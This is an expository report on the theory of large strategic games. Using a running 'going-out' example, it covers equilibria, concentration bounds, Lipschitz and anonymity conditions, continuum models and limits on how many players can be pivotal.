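# Large games in which each player matters little: pivotal players and fault-tolerant equilibria

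## Strategic games, equilibrium and averages over many players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people each make a choice and each person's result depends on what all of them choose. Economists use it to analyse markets, auctions and votes, and computer scientists use it to analyse networks whose users have their own interests. A large game is a game with many players. Much of the theory of large games concerns the case where no single player has much effect on any other, as when one more car on a motorway does not noticeably change anyone's journey.

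Game theorists have hoped since the field began that large numbers of players would make games easier to analyze. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern expressed this hope in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (quoted in the online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*), but they thought that a satisfactory theory for moderate numbers had to come first. Some economists later modeled large populations as a continuum, an infinity of players each too small to matter. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, survey work that instead keeps the number of players finite and looks for the size at which a game becomes well behaved. They prefer this approach because the community that a policy is meant for may be too small to treat as a continuum, and one person's effect on the others, however slight, is not always zero.

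### Players, strategies and payoffs

A strategic game consists of n players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. All players choose at the same time, without seeing what the others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, so a gain of 0.05 is one twentieth of the possible range.

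Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate nearly everything in their survey with one example, which this report calls the going-out game. They wrote it during the COVID-19 pandemic and call it a social isolation game. Each of n players either stays home or goes out. Staying home gives a fixed payoff h. Going out gives 1 − p, where p is the share of the other players who go out, so its payoff is highest when nobody else does. Suppose h = 0.4 and there are 1,001 players, so each player faces 1,000 others. If 300 of them go out, going out gives 0.7, which is better than staying home. If 800 go out, it gives 0.2, which is worse. The two choices give the same payoff when exactly 600 go out.

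A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "stay home". A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the pure strategies, such as "go out with probability 0.6", and players randomise independently. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player.

### Nash equilibrium

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined what he called an equilibrium point: a profile at which each player's strategy gives that player the highest possible payoff, provided that the strategies of the others do not change. In symbols, write σ for the profile, σᵢ for player i's part of it, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's part, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if

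uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy s that player i could use instead.

A strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies if no other strategy does better against them. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

Nash showed that a player at equilibrium gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best responses. The payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from its pure strategies, so putting any weight on one with less than the maximum payoff brings the average below the maximum. A player who randomises between two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from each, which makes mixed equilibria easier to find.

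In the going-out game, suppose everyone goes out with the same probability q. The expected share of others who are out is then q, so the expected payoff is 1 − q from going out and h from staying home. If q were below 1 − h, every player would go out for certain, and if q were above 1 − h, every player would stay home for certain. Both cases contradict the assumption that everyone goes out with probability q. The game's only symmetric equilibrium, meaning the only one in which all players use the same strategy, is therefore q = 1 − h. Both choices then have expected payoff h, so nobody can gain by switching. With h = 0.4, everyone goes out with probability 0.6.

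An equilibrium need not be good for the players. In this one each expects 0.4, the same as if the whole town stayed indoors. If everyone went out with probability 0.3 instead, each would expect 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. But then any player could expect 0.7 by going out for certain, so players would switch and the arrangement would not last.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. His proof takes any profile and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would give that player a higher payoff than the present mixture. This shift is a continuous map from the set of profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. That profile is an equilibrium, because the map leaves a profile unchanged only when no player has a better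 pure strategy to shift towards. Nash also applied the argument to symmetric profiles alone and showed that every such game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries.

### Near-equilibria and dominant strategies

Exact equality is a delicate thing to ask for, and most of the theorems about large games are about approximate equilibria. An ε-equilibrium is a profile at which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone:

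uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − ε for every player i and every alternative strategy s.

Suppose everyone in the going-out game goes out with probability 0.65 instead of the equilibrium probability of 0.6. Going out then gives a payoff of 0.35, staying home gives 0.4, and the mixture gives 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.3675. A player can gain at most 0.0325, by staying home for certain. So the profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 0.0325 or more.

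The tolerance ε limits how much each player could gain by switching strategies, but not how far the players' behaviour is from an exact equilibrium. If one action's payoff is 0.01 higher than another's whatever anybody does, a whole population choosing the worse action is at a 0.01-equilibrium, although in the only exact equilibrium everyone chooses the better one. How reassuring a small ε is depends on whether people bother to pursue gains of that size. They may well not if finding a better strategy or switching to it takes effort or money.

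A dominant strategy is a best response to every possible combination of the other players' strategies, so a player who has one need not predict what they will do. Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, contrast a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to that one profile, with a dominant-strategy equilibrium, where it is a best response to all profiles. Players often have no dominant strategy. In the going-out game, nobody has one when h lies strictly between 0 and 1, because going out gives a payoff of 1 if everybody else stays home and 0 if everybody else is out.

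### Private types

So far everyone has known everyone's payoffs, but in most crowds people differ in ways that others cannot see. Game theorists model this by giving each player a type, a piece of private information drawn at random before play begins. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai 2002) sets out the version that much of the later theory builds on. Each player's type is drawn independently of the others, from probabilities that everyone knows. Players learn only their own type and then act. Payoffs may depend on everyone's types and actions. A strategy now assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each type the player might have. The definitions of equilibrium carry over, except that the expected payoff also averages over types.

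Gradwohl and Kalai give the going-out game this form by making the value of staying home private. Player i gets hᵢ at home, where chance draws each hᵢ independently from the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Going out still pays 1 minus the share of others who are out. At equilibrium there is a cutoff C: players with hᵢ below C go out and the rest stay home. For this to work, a player whose home is worth exactly C must be indifferent. The expected share of others out is the probability that a type falls below C, so going out pays the probability that a type is at least C, and the cutoff has to satisfy

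C = Pr(hᵢ ≥ C).

If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then C = 1 − C, so the cutoff is 0.5 and on average half the players are out. If people instead tend to like their homes, so that the probability of a value below x is x², then C = 1 − C². The cutoff is then about 0.618, and on average about 38.2% of the players are out.

Private types also make mixed strategies somewhat less puzzling. In the original game, an indifferent player has no reason to go out with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 or 1; 0.6 is the equilibrium probability only because it keeps everyone else indifferent. With private values, almost every player strictly prefers one action and takes it, but their behaviour still looks random to an observer who cannot see the types.

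### How far an average strays

Both versions of the game use an expected share, but players' payoffs depend on the actual share. With two players and h = 0.4, each goes out with probability 0.6. Both go out 36% of the time, and each then gets 0 when staying home would have paid 0.4. Both stay home 16% of the time, and each then gets 0.4 when going out would have paid 1. So in 52% of plays both players wish they had chosen otherwise, although neither made a mistake given what they knew beforehand.

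A large crowd is more predictable, and Hoeffding's inequality measures by how much. Let X₁, …, X_N be independent random quantities, each between 0 and 1, and let X̄ be their average. For any δ greater than 0,

Pr(|X̄ − E[X̄]| ≥ δ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nδ²),

where E[X̄] is the expected value of the average. In words, the probability that an average misses its expected value by δ or more falls exponentially as the number of quantities grows, and the exponent contains the square of the miss. The quantities must be independent, but as Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states the result, they need not follow the same distribution. That matters for games in which different players use different strategies.

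This proof sketch follows Goel's (2025) lecture notes, *Concentration II*. It uses the exponential of t times the miss, for some positive number t. Because the quantities are independent, the expected value of this exponential is a product with one factor for each quantity. A lemma, also due to Hoeffding, shows that each factor is at most exp(t²/(8N²)), using only the fact that each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The product is then at most exp(t²/(8N)), so the probability of a miss of δ or more on the high side is at most exp(t²/(8N) − tδ). Choosing t = 4Nδ minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2Nδ²). The same bound holds for misses on the low side, which accounts for the factor 2.

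In the earlier example with 1,001 players and h = 0.4, suppose each of the other 1,000 players scores 1 for going out and 0 for staying home. The average score is then the share of others who are out, and its expected value is 0.6. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, so the probability that the share differs from 0.6 by 0.05 or more is at most 2·exp(−5), about 1.3%. When the share is within 0.05 of 0.6, going out gives a payoff between 0.35 and 0.45, and a player who knew the true share would gain less than 0.05 by switching.

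The bound is cautious because it uses the range of each score and ignores the variance. A normal approximation puts the true probability near 0.14%. The bound is no help for small groups. With 100 others and the same δ, it is 2·exp(−0.5), which is more than 1. Halving δ takes four times as many players for the same guarantee, so predicting the share to within 0.01 with the same 1.3% risk takes 25,000 others.

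Gradwohl and Kalai give the tail probability for this game as roughly exp(−δn), but the correct form is exp(−2δ²n). With δ = 0.05 and a thousand players, their expression gives exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²², which is about nineteen orders of magnitude smaller than the true probability. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, because for any fixed δ the probability falls exponentially in n, but calculating how many players are enough requires the squared δ.

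All of this depends on the players choosing independently. If the 1,000 others all followed the same weather forecast, and it led them to go out with probability 0.6, the expected share going out would still be 0.6, but the actual share would always be 0 or 1, however many people there were.

### When can a player rely on the others?

Nash's definition considers one player deviating at a time while everyone else keeps the same strategy, and his theory assumes that players neither communicate nor collaborate. Real players may see what others are doing before they decide, talk to each other, act in groups, and sometimes make choices that make no sense for them. A dominant strategy remains a player's best choice despite all this, but an ordinary Nash equilibrium strategy may not.

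Having many players doesn't by itself protect an equilibrium against unreliable players, and it can make the equilibrium more vulnerable. Suppose each player can either take a safe payoff of 0.5 or join a project that pays 1 if everybody joins and 0 otherwise. Everybody joining is a Nash equilibrium, but Kalai and Kalai call it fragile because a single defector gives the others a reason to leave. If each player independently fails to join with probability 0.001, a player in a group of ten can expect the other nine all to join with probability 0.99, so joining is better than taking the safe payoff. In a group of a thousand, the probability that the other 999 all join is only 0.37, so the safe payoff is better.

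In the going-out game, a few unreliable people hardly matter. If ten of the 1,000 others go out regardless of their own payoffs, the expected share out rises from 0.6 to 0.604 and the value of going out falls from 0.4 to 0.396. One player's action can change another's payoff by at most 0.001 in this game, but by as much as 1 in the project. A player's equilibrium strategy is sure to be a best choice only if the others follow the equilibrium too. When does having many players make it safer to rely on the others doing so, and how many players does it take?

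## What makes a game large

A game with many players is not necessarily large in any useful sense. In the two-person going-out game with h = 0.4, both players wish they had chosen otherwise in 52% of plays. If 999 people join who also choose between home and outside, but whose choices affect nobody else's payoff, the game has 1,001 players and the original two still both regret their choices in 52% of plays. Gradwohl and Kalai use such additions, which they call dummy players, to argue that a definition of largeness must account for how payoffs depend on the other players.

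### The expert game

An equilibrium can be fragile even when every player has a stake in the outcome. *Structural Robustness of Large Games* (Kalai 2006) describes a game in which each of n players chooses one of two computers, I or M. Each computer is equally likely to be the better one, and only player 1, an expert, knows which is. Anyone who chooses the better computer gets 1, and anyone else gets 0. Kalai's 2002 draft instead rewards the other players for matching the expert's choice, which is equivalent when the expert chooses the better computer.

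In one equilibrium the expert chooses the better computer and everyone else tosses a coin. A non-expert expects 0.5 from either computer, so nobody can gain by switching. But if the players then see what the expert chose, about half of the others, or about 500 people in a game with 1,001 players, would each gain 1 by changing computers. The chance that every non-expert guesses right, so that nobody wants to change, is one in four with three players and one in 1,024 with eleven.

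Adding players does not reduce the uncertainty about payoffs, because all of it comes from a single random draw, the expert's type. The other players' coin tosses average out as the group grows, but nobody's payoff depends on them.

### The Lipschitz constant

The expert can change another player's payoff from 0 to 1. In the going-out game with 1,001 players, nobody can change another's payoff by more than 0.001. Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, measure this difference with the Lipschitz constant, the most that one player's change of action can alter another player's payoff:

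λ = max |uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, b₋ᵢ)|.

The maximum is over every player i, every action aᵢ, and every pair a₋ᵢ, b₋ᵢ of action profiles for the other players that differ in exactly one player's action. Player i's own action is the same in both terms, so a low λ does not limit how much players can affect their own payoffs. If k opponents change their actions one after another, each change moves player i's payoff by at most λ, so the total change is at most kλ. In games with private types, the definition compares profiles that differ in one opponent's type, action or both.

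In the going-out game, a player at home gets h whatever the others do. For a player who is out, one other person's change of action moves both the share p and the payoff 1 − p by 1/(n − 1), so λ = 1/(n − 1). Although each player has little effect on another's payoff, their combined effect can be large. If all 1,000 others switch from home to out, the payoff from going out falls from 1 to 0. If λ were much smaller than 1/n, even all the others together could hardly affect a player, and the game would be close to n separate decisions.

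Because λ is a maximum, one influential player is enough to make it large. This is a drawback when modeling a market where a few big institutions trade alongside many individuals. For such cases, *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) gives each player a separate constant λᵢ, the most that player i can change anyone else's payoff, and limits the sum of these constants.

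The Lipschitz constant λ can also be high for reasons that don't affect anyone's decision. Suppose we halve the payoffs in the going-out game and give everyone else an extra 0.5 whenever the mayor goes out. By going out, the mayor now raises the payoff of anyone at home by 0.5 and that of anyone outside by almost as much, but the extra is the same in both places, so nobody's choice depends on it. Azrieli and Shmaya, who credit this observation to the economist Roger Myerson, therefore offer a second measure, which is how much one opponent can change what a player gains by switching from one action to another. This measure is never more than 2λ, so it is low when λ is low, but it can also be low when λ is high, as in the mayor example.

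### How low the constant must be

A low Lipschitz constant makes payoffs predictable. Suppose N other players choose independently. Then the payoff from any action of player i differs from its expected value by r or more with probability at most

2·exp(−r²/(2Nλ²)).

Azrieli and Shmaya take this bound from the mathematics of concentration of measure, which also includes Hoeffding's inequality. The bound applies to any payoff that no single opponent can change by more than λ, even if the payoff is not an average. With N = 1,000, λ = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the bound is 2·exp(−5), about 1.3%. Hoeffding's inequality gave the same figure for a miss of only 0.05, so the more general bound is less sharp. For the expert game, where λ = 1, the bound is close to 2 and gives no information.

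Since the exponent contains Nλ², the bound is useful only if λ is small compared with 1/√N. Whether a given λ counts as low therefore depends on the number of players. Azrieli and Shmaya illustrate this with a town whose one restaurant people like busy but not crowded. Suppose the town has 2,000,001 people. Eating out pays 1 if the number of other diners is within 477 of one million, and 0.01 less for each person beyond that range, down to 0. Eating at home pays a little over one half, which is the average payoff from eating out when everyone else tosses a coin to decide. Everyone tossing a coin is therefore an equilibrium. No player can change another's payoff by more than 0.01.

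However, the number of diners typically differs from one million by about 700, which is more than the width of the range in which the payoff changes. In about nine plays out of ten, eating out pays exactly 1 or exactly 0. Either the people at home or the people in the restaurant could then have gained about half of the possible range of payoffs by choosing otherwise. A constant of 0.01 is high for a town of two million, though it would be low for a group of a hundred.

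### Anonymity

Anonymity is a separate property from the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much each of the other players can affect a player's payoff. A game is anonymous if player i's payoff stays the same whenever two other players swap their types and actions. The payoff then depends only on i's own type and action and on how many others have each type and action. For example, if a thousand people each choose between staying home and going outside, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of choices. In an anonymous game, a player who knows their own action needs to know only how many people went outside, a number between 0 and 1,000, to work out their payoff.

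Players may still have different payoff functions and different probabilities for their own types, which is why Kalai calls such games semi-anonymous. Gradwohl and Kalai also mention a broader class, aggregative games, in which the other players' actions matter only through some summary of them, such as the total pollution from factories of different sizes.

The expert game is anonymous because its rule names no player. Choosing a computer pays 1 if some player has the type "knows that this computer is better". A single player's type can therefore affect everyone's payoff, so anonymity does not imply that players have little effect on each other.

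### Four games

The two properties are independent, as four versions of the going-out game show.

| Game | λ | Anonymous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going out pays 1 minus the share of all others who are out | 1/(n − 1) | yes | yes |
| Going out pays 0.75 until more than half of the others are out, then 0.5 | 0.25 | yes | no |
| Going out pays 1 minus the share of one's 200 neighbours who are out | 0.005 | no | yes |
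| Going out pays 1 if one's only neighbour stays home, otherwise 0 | 1 | no | no |

The game with a jump in its payoff is a variation on an example by Gradwohl and Kalai. In their example, the payoff from going out rises from 1/2 to 3/4 as the crowd passes one half, but they also assume that going out pays less as more people do it, so the table has the payoff fall instead. One person can move the crowd across the threshold in a game of any size, so λ stays at 0.25. The players' own incentives bring the crowd close to one half, where a single person can matter. If staying home pays 0.625, players are indifferent only when the crowd is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, so in the symmetric equilibrium everyone goes out with a probability close to one half. Afterwards, either each person at home or each person outside could have gained 0.125 by choosing differently.

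Random mistakes can reduce such a jump. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* (2020) shows that small random disturbances to every player's action lower the Lipschitz constant of an anonymous game, because no player can be sure that their choice will be decisive. Suppose that each of the 1,001 players does the opposite of what they intended with probability 0.1. One person's intention then matters only if the others land exactly on the threshold, which happens with a probability of at most about 4%. The intention's effect on anyone's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to less than 0.01.

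The game with 200 neighbours is not anonymous, because it matters whether the person who goes out lives next door or across town. It is still fairly predictable. If the neighbours choose independently, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the share who are out differs from its expected value by 0.1 or more with probability at most 3.7%. Azrieli and Shmaya require the number of neighbours to be large relative to the whole population, because the more players there are, the more likely it is that somebody's neighbours behave unusually.

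If 1,000 people have only one neighbour each, they are playing 500 separate copies of the two-person game. In each pair there is a 52% chance that both people regret their choice, so it is practically certain that somebody among the 1,000 does.

### Kalai's continuity condition

Kalai combines anonymity with a kind of continuity. The possible types and actions come from finite lists that are the same for games of every size. Each player's payoff depends only on their own type and action and on the distribution of opponents' types and actions, meaning the share of opponents with each combination. Kalai also requires the payoff functions to be uniformly equicontinuous. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0, the same for every player and every number of players, such that each payoff function changes by less than ε between any two distributions less than δ apart.

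The condition applies to a family of games because any single finite game satisfies it. With 1,001 players, the share of others who are out can take only 1,001 values, and one can always draw a continuous curve through the payoffs at those values. The condition fails only when the curves become steeper without limit as the number of players grows, as they do in the restaurant game. The expert game also fails it. If the expert's type changes from "I is better" to "M is better", the shares of these two types change from (1/n, 0) to (0, 1/n). This difference shrinks towards zero as n grows, but payoffs still change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

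In a family that meets Kalai's condition, the Lipschitz constant falls towards zero as players are added, because one opponent's change affects a smaller share of the distribution. It can fall more slowly than 1/n. Suppose the payoff from going out is 1 − √p instead of 1 − p. When nobody else is out, the first person to go out lowers this payoff by 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.032 with 1,001 players. This λ is too high for the general bound on payoffs to be useful, but the game is anonymous, so a player only needs to predict the share. With h = 0.4, everyone goes out with probability 0.36 in the symmetric equilibrium. The actual share is within 0.05 of that with probability at least 98.7%, and the payoff from going out is then between 0.36 and 0.44.

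Kalai's use of types lets his anonymity condition cover games in which players have different roles. In a market with n sellers and n buyers, a seller's payoff depends on what the buyers do. The buyers are not interchangeable with the other sellers, so the game does not look anonymous. Kalai introduces two types, "seller" and "buyer", and has each player draw the right one with probability 1. The seller's payoff then depends on the actions of opponents whose type is "buyer", whoever they are. Types can represent locations, professions or social groups in the same way. This works only because the list of types is finite and stays the same as the game grows. If every player could have their own type, any game would count as anonymous.

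Kalai's theorem on changes in the rules of play assumes this condition and independent types. The condition is stronger than necessary, as Kalai points out, because continuity has to hold only near the play expected in equilibrium. If the payoff from staying home were 0.3 in the game with a jump at one half, everyone would go out for certain, and the jump would make no difference because it is so far from the actual crowd.

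### Earlier and later conditions

Continuity was used earlier in game theory to prove that equilibria exist. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, did this for a broad class of games with private types. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) summarizes their conditions as uniformly continuous payoffs and absolutely continuous information. Payoffs are continuous if a slight change in an action, such as a firm producing one more ton, changes them only slightly. The information condition excludes games in which players' types depend too closely on each other, such as when two firms' costs can take any value in a range but are always equal.

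Gradwohl and Kalai list Milgrom and Weber's continuity among the variants of low sensitivity, but it concerns how far an action moves, whereas Kalai's continuity concerns how many players change their actions. A market with two firms can satisfy Milgrom and Weber's condition even if one firm could wipe out the other's profit by flooding the market. Any game with finitely many types and actions satisfies it, including the expert game at every size. The condition helps prove that equilibria exist, but it does not show that a game is large.

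Joyee Deb and Ehud Kalai (2015) kept low sensitivity but dropped anonymity, so each player may affect each of the others differently. According to Gradwohl and Kalai, their model also allows types and actions to be lists of numbers, such as prices and quantities, rather than items from a finite set. But it requires a lower λ. Azrieli and Shmaya describe an earlier version of the result as covering Lipschitz constants of order 1/n, meaning at most L/n for some fixed number L. A network game in which everyone's neighbours make up a fifth of the population has λ of about 5/n, so it qualifies. The game with payoff 1 − √p meets Kalai's condition but not this one.

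### A continuum of players

All these conditions describe games in which one player matters little, whereas David Schmeidler's 1973 model assumes that one player does not matter at all. As Azrieli and Shmaya summarise it, the players form a continuum and a player's payoff depends on the others only through an average over the whole population, so a change by one person has no effect on anyone else.

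Modeling the players as a continuum simplifies the analysis. In a continuum version of the going-out game with h = 0.4, exactly 60% of the population goes out, both choices give a payoff of exactly 0.4, and there is no need for ε or for bounds on how far turnout may deviate from its expected value. Schmeidler proved that equilibria in pure strategies exist in his model. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) studies games in which an action's payoff falls as more people choose it. With finitely many players, these games often have several equilibria, but the continuum version nearly always has just one.

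However, a real community may be too small to treat as a continuum, and some games do not fit the continuum model. The expert game is one, because a single expert among infinitely many players cannot affect an average. The model also cannot explain when a player's influence is small, because it assumes this from the start.

Continuum models also have technical problems. Kalai notes in his 2006 survey that describing a continuum of players who all randomise independently takes non-standard mathematics. Khan, Rath and colleagues found in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* that representing players with different traits as points on an ordinary interval leads to pathologies, and that a richer set of players is needed to guarantee pure equilibria. Finite models avoid these problems, but their results are approximate and depend on probability bounds that may require more players than necessary.

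Some recent work finds an equilibrium in a game with a continuum of players and then checks it in a finite game. Chen, Wu and Xu (2024), in *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players*, let each player in a finite game use the mixed strategy from a symmetric equilibrium of the continuum version. If payoffs are continuous, these strategies form an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the number of players grows. Kalai and Shmaya (2018), in *Large strategic dynamic interactions*, analyse players who reason as if they were part of a continuum, and calculate how far their beliefs can be from what happens in the finite group.

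The continuum can mislead when some player can observe individuals. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* considers one large player, such as a government, facing many small players whose actions it observes separately. As the population grows, the equilibria approach those of the continuum version if the large player observes the small players' actions with some noise and has a limited number of actions. Without noise, the large player could make its choice depend on exactly what one small player did, and that player would then have a real influence on the outcome however large the population.

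## How many players can be pivotal

A low Lipschitz constant limits each player's effect on the others by assumption, but collective outcomes rarely satisfy that assumption. If a town builds a bridge only when enough residents ask for it, then at some combinations of answers, changing one resident's answer moves the outcome from 0 to 1. But a resident who answers without knowing the others' answers needs to know how likely such a combination is. If everyone's answer is somewhat random, only a limited number of residents can expect to have a noticeable effect, whatever rule the town uses and however many people live there.

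### Influence and noise

Suppose each of n players produces a signal, such as a yes or a no on a survey form, and a rule turns the n signals into an outcome f between 0 and 1. If a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, 1 means it builds and 0 means it doesn't, so the expected outcome is the probability that it builds. *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 2000) defines a player's influence as the largest difference the player's action can make to the expected outcome, given the rule and how the others play. A player is α-pivotal if their influence exceeds α.

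When a player can pick the signal directly, the influence of player i is

Vᵢ = max (E[f | sᵢ = s] − E[f | sᵢ = s′]),

where sᵢ is the player's signal, E[f | sᵢ = s] is the expected outcome when that signal is s, and the maximum is over all pairs of signals s and s′. Take three residents who decide by majority, and suppose the other two are equally likely to say yes or no. If the first resident says yes, the town builds unless both of the others say no, which has probability 1/4. If the first resident says no, the town builds only if both of the others say yes. The probability of building is therefore 3/4 after a yes and 1/4 after a no, and each resident has an influence of 1/2.

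The result also needs noise, meaning that players do not fully control their own signals. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) states this condition explicitly, following Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's setup. Chance turns each player's action into a signal, independently for each player, and the collective outcome depends on the actions only through the signals. Whatever the action, every possible signal has at least some fixed positive probability η. For example, if people choosing between "yes" and "no" tick the wrong box one time in ten, then η = 0.1.

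A player's action only changes the odds of the different signals, so it cannot move the expected outcome by more than Vᵢ, and any limit on Vᵢ also limits the action's effect. In the survey with one wrong tick in ten, choosing which box to tick has 0.8 times the influence of the tick itself.

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky prove upper bounds on the number of α-pivotal players and on average influence. Both bounds hold for every rule and every way of playing, and majority rule attains them. The bound on the number depends on α and the noise but not on n, so it is the same for a village and a city. In an earlier working paper, *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (1996), they call it surprising that a simple majority vote has as many pivotal players as any rule can have.

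### A proof by splitting the variance

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky used a combinatorial argument. *A note on the number of α-pivotal players* (Becker, 2012) gives a shorter proof of a bound of the same form, with a slightly worse constant. The idea, taken from an appendix to a 1990 paper on bargaining by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, is to treat the outcome's variance as a fixed total and show that each pivotal player accounts for a separate share of it.

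Before anybody's signal is known, the best forecast of the outcome is its expected value, m. Learning player i's signal changes the forecast by

Dᵢ = E[f | sᵢ] − m.

The average of Dᵢ is zero, because the forecast is right on average. Its variance, E[Dᵢ²], measures how informative this one signal is.

The proof uses two facts about these changes. First, if the signals of players i and j are independent, then so are Dᵢ and Dⱼ. Both average zero, so E[DᵢDⱼ] = 0. Second, Dᵢ is by definition the average of f − m given player i's signal, so E[(f − m)Dᵢ] = E[Dᵢ²].

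Now take the part of the outcome that remains after subtracting all the individual changes, f − m − ΣDᵢ. The average of its square cannot be negative. Expanding the square and using the two facts gives

0 ≤ E[(f − m − ΣDᵢ)²] = Var(f) − 2ΣE[Dᵢ²] + ΣE[Dᵢ²] = Var(f) − ΣE[Dᵢ²].

So the players' separate contributions add up to at most the variance of the outcome. An outcome between 0 and 1 has f² ≤ f, so its variance is at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4:

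ΣE[Dᵢ²] ≤ Var(f) ≤ 1/4.

An α-pivotal player has two signals, s and s′, whose values of Dᵢ are more than α apart. Call these values a and b. Each of the two signals has probability at least η, so the player's contribution is at least η(a² + b²). For any two numbers, a² + b² is at least (a − b)²/2, so the contribution is more than ηα²/2. If there are k such players, kηα²/2 is less than 1/4, and therefore

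k < 1/(2ηα²).

In the majority vote among three residents who toss fair coins, each signal moves the forecast from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, so it contributes (1/4)² = 1/16 to the outcome's variance. The three contributions add up to 3/16, but the variance is 4/16. The remaining 1/16 comes from how the signals combine, which can't be seen from any one signal alone.

With fair coins, η is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1/α², so fewer than 400 players can each have an influence of more than 0.05 on the outcome. If η is 0.1, the limit is 2,000. When there are only two signals, player i's contribution is exactly η(1 − η)Vᵢ², which lowers the limit for η = 0.1 to about 1,111 and leaves the limit for fair coins at 400.

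A variance of 1/4 is the worst case. The variance is smaller when the decision nearly always goes the same way, so fewer people can be pivotal. For example, if the rule leads the town to build only one time in ten, the variance is 0.09, and with fair-coin signals fewer than 144 people can be 0.05-pivotal.

### Majority rule

In a majority vote among an odd number n of people who toss fair coins, one vote matters only if the other n − 1 split evenly. Cerf (2024), in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function*, gives the probability of this for large n as approximately

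√(2/(πn)).

The probability that a given voter is pivotal is about 0.08 for n = 101 and just over 0.05 for n = 255, so all 255 voters are 0.05-pivotal. With 257 voters, the probability is just under 0.05, and none of them are. A bigger town can still have 255 residents who are 0.05-pivotal if the rule counts only 255 votes.

With fair coins, no rule has a larger total influence than majority rule. Score each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and let S be the total score. (For anyone whose yes makes the outcome less likely, reverse the scores.) A player's influence is then twice the expected value of f times that player's score. Summed over the players, the total influence is 2·E[f·S]. Since f lies between 0 and 1, this total is largest when f is 1 whenever S is positive and 0 whenever S is negative, which is majority rule. Cerf credits Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai with an argument that majority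 maximizes the expected number of decisive voters, which for a majority vote equals the total influence.

The argument also covers k players in a larger population. Averaging the outcome over everyone else's signals gives a rule for the k players in which each has the same influence as before. If each of them has an influence above α, a majority vote among k players gives each voter at least their average influence, which is also above α. With fair coins, the largest possible number of α-pivotal players is therefore the size of the largest majority vote in which a voter's influence exceeds α.

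| α | The variance proof allows fewer than | The most that any rule can have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 255 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 6,365 |

The two columns differ by a factor close to π/2, about 1.57. In a large majority vote, the voters' separate contributions add up to only 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. The proof allows for them to account for all of it, as they do when a dictator's signal alone determines the outcome, but then only the dictator is pivotal.

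### Average influence

The same inequality limits the average. With fair coins each player contributes Vᵢ²/4, so the squared influences add up to at most 1 and their average is at most 1/n. The average of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of the average of their squares, so the average influence is at most

1/√n.

For 1,001 players this is about 0.032, and a majority vote comes to 0.025. With other signals the limit is 1/√(2ηn).

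An average influence of 1/√n still allows the total influence to grow as √n, and in a majority vote among 1,001 people the total is about 25. The Margulis–Russo formula, which Cerf derives for rules under which an additional yes vote never changes the outcome from yes to no, equates total influence with the rate at which the probability of a yes outcome rises as everyone becomes more likely to vote yes. Small individual influences can therefore add up to a large effect when something moves everyone in the same direction. If each voter's probability of voting yes goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the probability of a yes majority goes from 0.50 to about 0.74, although no individual could have shifted it by more than about 0.025.

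### Why the noise matters

The bound 1/(2ηα²) grows as η falls, and so does the number of players who can be pivotal. *The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) describes an example by Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky. Each player votes with probability p and otherwise abstains, and those who vote are equally likely to say yes or no. The majority of votes cast decides, with a coin toss for ties. If p = 0.2, each kind of vote has probability 0.1, so η = 0.1. About 1,270 players can be 0.05-pivotal, compared with the 2,000 that the variance proof allows. On average, only about 255 of them vote. The rest are equally pivotal by definition, because each could have voted, but their votes are too rare to account for much of the variance.

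Without noise, every player can be pivotal. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a group whose members see a single public signal, which is 0 if everybody cooperates and 1 if anybody defects. If all the others are certain to cooperate, each member's choice determines the signal, whether the group has two members or a million. This resembles the joint project that succeeds only if everybody joins.

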